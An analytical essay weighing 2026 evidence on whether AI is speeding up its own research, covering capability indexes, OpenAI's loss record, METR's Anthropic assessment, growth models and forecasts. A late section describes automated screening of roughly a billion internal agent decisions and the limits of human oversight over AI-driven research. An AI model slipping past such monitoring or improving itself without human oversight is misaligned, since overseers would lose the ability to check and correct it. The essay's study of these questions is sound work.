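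Progress on this measure has clearly sped up, but the timing suggests that the cause was a human invention, reasoning models, which get more reinforcement learning and use more computation on each answer. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three had accelerated around the time companies introduced these models. AI agents were not yet good enough then to have contributed much. The fourth, an index based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, fitted a straight line throughout. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that recent training hadn't focused on such conditions.

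The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, shows a similar pattern. Its highest score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, roughly twice the earlier pace. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's score from two months before, when the trend would have added about 2.5. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record a week later, so the gain wasn't limited to one company. But two months is a short time, and nobody knows whether a point at 170 represents as much progress as a point at 130.

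### A break in the loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining losses for networks going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is the error a network makes in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code that the networks hadn't trained on, and gives it as the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting what comes next is, on average, as uncertain as predicting a coin toss.

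Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Scaling alone should produce a slight slowdown, because each multiplication of computing power cuts the loss by about the same percentage, and therefore by a smaller amount each time. If a fourfold annual increase in computing power had produced the earlier rate, computing power alone would have had to grow at least 16,000-fold a year (4⁷) to produce the later one.

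So something other than chips probably changed, but it may not have been AI. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas from human researchers, and then put to work chips it had been unable to use.

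A rough calculation shows that a backlog could produce much of the break. Suppose OpenAI's research improved the loss by a steady 0.047 a year from late 2022, but none of the last two years' gains reached a model until February 2026. The published record would show a fall of about 0.02 a year up to then, and then a drop of about 0.13 over the next nine months. METR's second line implies a drop of 0.12. The break could therefore have happened without a feedback loop, though this doesn't prove that the backlog explanation is right. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, the backlog will no longer explain it.

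Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's break shows the opposite pattern, in which the loss left its old trend but two capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December that offers a possible reason. Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a better base network need not produce a proportionally better finished model.

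OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027. By that forecast, the strongest form of AI speeding up its own development has not happened yet.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI itself is responsible comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers.

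They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

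Outsiders can't check the most important step because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress, to keep it from competitors. METR took no payment, but one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. The public figures are better evidence of an acceleration than of its cause.

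In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI must have helped researchers if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes one unit a year, doubling the total to four while compute still contributes one requires methods to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as usual. Cotra's estimate is two to three times.

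Finding better methods takes experiments as well as thought. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the pace of discovery follows

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the pace of research takes nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much. That is like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day. Anthropic's employees informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to her estimate, but her estimate depends heavily on the formula.

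Others explain the acceleration differently. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup might therefore be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted the data quite well.

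Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because their scores kept rising at the faster rate. Those scores are evidence against a jump alone, but much weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, which also predicts a lasting change of slope. Another year of data would help, since a late gain from reinforcement learning should leave a straight line, while a strengthening feedback loop should bend it upwards.

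### Programmers who thought they were faster

Employees' estimates of their own speed are weak evidence because people are not good at making them. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects that most had worked on for years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred the use of AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time. They took 19 per cent longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

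METR (2026) reported newer data in February that no longer showed the slowdown found with the tools of early 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4 per cent less. METR thought both savings were probably underestimates, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted it. This reluctance to work without AI made the trial hard to run, but it also suggests that the tools were useful.

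The gap between belief and measurement in the first trial has persisted. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, people typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Speeding up a task adds less value if the task was less important. The same month, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the company had counted a missing answer as a no.

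Measures of output don't depend on what people believe, but they have other problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could achieve. For example, if coding and everything else contribute equally, as labour and experiments do in Cotra's formula, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. One reason for caution, given in METR's *Notes*, is that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one well-known benchmark.

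Estimates of how much AI has sped up its own development have varied widely within a single year. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. Kwa's estimate in July was above 2 times, and Cotra's in November was about 10 times. Some of that increase is probably real, but the three estimates measure different things, so they can't be treated as a single trend.

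### Google DeepMind sees no speed-up

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration. Although AI wrote most of the lab's production code, the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model beat the trend, which the lab attributed to extra computing power and investment.

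The lab also reported that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This does not tightly limit how much work could have sped up, because a programmer who once spent a day on a change may now spend an hour steering it, and the change still counts towards the 88 per cent. The speed-up would have been only about 14 per cent if those changes had taken as long as ever and the other 12 per cent had taken no time. The steady index is much stronger evidence, because it measures results.

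On 29 November The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. As an executive, he has commercial reasons to say so, but he could be right without contradicting the October report. If ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research just to keep a steady pace, and AI may have supplied the extra research that once came from new employees. In that case, AI would have kept progress from slowing without causing an intelligence explosion.

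### Can labour replace chips?

Hawkins argued that a fast mind must still wait for its experiments. In AI research, that wait depends largely on chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of released models. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months. A wait of that length wouldn't stop rapid progress, as long as it didn't keep growing.

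Suppose AI supplies unlimited researchers but the number of chips stays the same. How much faster could research go? Economists often model two inputs with this formula:

research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root that Cotra used. The table starts with one unit of each input and then adds only labour.

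| How well labour replaces chips | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Moderately (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Cotra's formula (ρ = 0) | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| Easily (ρ = 0.61) | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The table's rows barely differ in their first steps, then diverge sharply. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that automated researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments, which corresponds to the rows near the top. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, replied that better researchers would choose more informative experiments and learn more from small ones, and that more efficient software would let them run more experiments on the same chips. He thought computing power was a weaker bottleneck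 than evidence from ordinary industries suggests.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 with about a decade of data on staffing, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their first analysis counted all research computing power equally, and its result matched the bottom row of the table. Their second assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the best current models, which get more expensive every year. That one change moved the result to the top row.

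METR's assessment is indirect evidence on this. The second row allows at most a doubling, so if AI labour has made methods improve two to three times as fast, labour must be a better substitute than that row requires. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

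### Estimates of r

Even with enough chips, an explosion needs r, the returns to research, to be above 1. Researchers estimate r by comparing past research effort in a field with how much its software improved. Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this in 2024 for several kinds of software. Their central estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought took 0.4 to 3.6 as a plausible range for AI as a whole, with a middle value of about 1.2.

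The growth model's results vary widely across that range. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a thousandfold improvement in software takes two and a half years at r = 3.6, about six years at r = 1.2 and about 18,000 years at r = 0.4. Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a roughly 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

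Past data may also mislead, because researchers in all these fields had more computing power each year. Some of the progress that appears to come from research effort came from that added computing power, so r could be lower if only labour grew. However, counting only efficiency gains leaves out new abilities, and including them would make r higher.

The acceleration at Anthropic is weaker evidence about r than it may appear. Suppose r is 0.5, which is too low for an explosion, and human researchers have just doubled software quality in 12 months. The next doubling would take them 48 months because it needs four times as much research. If AI now makes the work go ten times as fast, that doubling takes 4.8 months, which would look like the start of an explosion. But the two after it take 9.6 and 19.2 months, because each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, while the speed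 of research only doubles.

Automation can therefore cause a sharp acceleration on either side of the boundary. The two cases differ in whether doublings keep getting shorter after AI has taken over most of the work, and in 2026 it had not. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, superintelligence could arrive within a year. This extrapolates the curve correctly, but it assumes a value of r that the evidence can't yet establish.

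### The shortage of memory chips

Hawkins said that exponential growth always runs out of matter, energy and time. In 2026, AI companies ran into one such limit, a shortage of the fast memory chips they need, along with processors, to train and run large models. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, the market researcher IDC found that supply agreements and AI orders had taken up about half of the world's available memory capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14 per cent.

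So far, phone buyers have felt the shortage more than AI companies, which can pay more. But AI companies can't keep taking chips from other buyers for long. Going from half of the world's memory to all of it is one doubling, and it would leave none for anything else. After that, supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers build factories, which takes years, and software can't much speed up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

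This shortage is a real limit on scaling, and it fits Hawkins's argument better than any other evidence in the record. Its effect on an intelligence explosion depends on whether software research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips, which the table above addresses. If it can, the shortage delays larger models, but existing chips still run better ones. If it can't, AI companies will have trouble turning labour into progress just when they have the most of it.

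### Who chooses, who checks and who decides

Lanier holds that people remain the agents and that talk of machines improving themselves hides people's role. He is still mostly right about choosing what to study. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can't practise choosing research directions the way they practise proofs, because nobody can judge the choice until long afterwards. METR found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

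Lanier's claim fits checking much less well. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August. That month, the company's screening examined more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. At one second per decision, a person would need about 32 years without sleep to review a billion, so software must do nearly all of this screening. People write its rules and look at some of what it catches. They are responsible for the system in the sense Lanier cares about, but they don't see most of what happens in it.

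People still decide which models to release, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. That gives them less control over the feedback loop than it seems to, because a company can use a model for research before releasing it, or without releasing it at all. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, defined roughly as twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold by then.

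The people who run these companies talk as if they could slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's hope that publishing the loss record will help companies agree on a pace. Pachocki suggests that each company should stop at agreed limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing its own loss curve, and wrote that self-improvement without human oversight must not happen. He also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure. The exchange supports Lanier's view that the pace is a human choice, although competitors have to make it together and none had yet stopped.

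### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026 Todd scored the previous 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

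This weakens the case for dismissing short timelines because most experts give longer ones. It also weakens the suspicion that company leaders exaggerate to raise money, since their forecasts came closest. But the misses are not fully independent. Someone who underestimates one trend will get revenue, mathematics and programming wrong together, so many misses may result from a single mistake.

The missed forecasts also don't show that progress is feeding on itself, because a forecaster can miss by a wide margin just by getting the rate of steady exponential growth wrong. If a quantity doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 32-fold in 18 months. A forecaster who expects the old doubling time of seven months would predict only sixfold growth.

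Forecasts of when AI research will be automated have also moved much earlier. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple model, summarised in METR's notes, to predict that AI would do 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. By November, Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures had Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation starts from a rise of 25 percentage points in five months, and the remaining work includes choosing research directions, where the models have improved least. Even if the date proves right, r will determine how much faster the research then goes.
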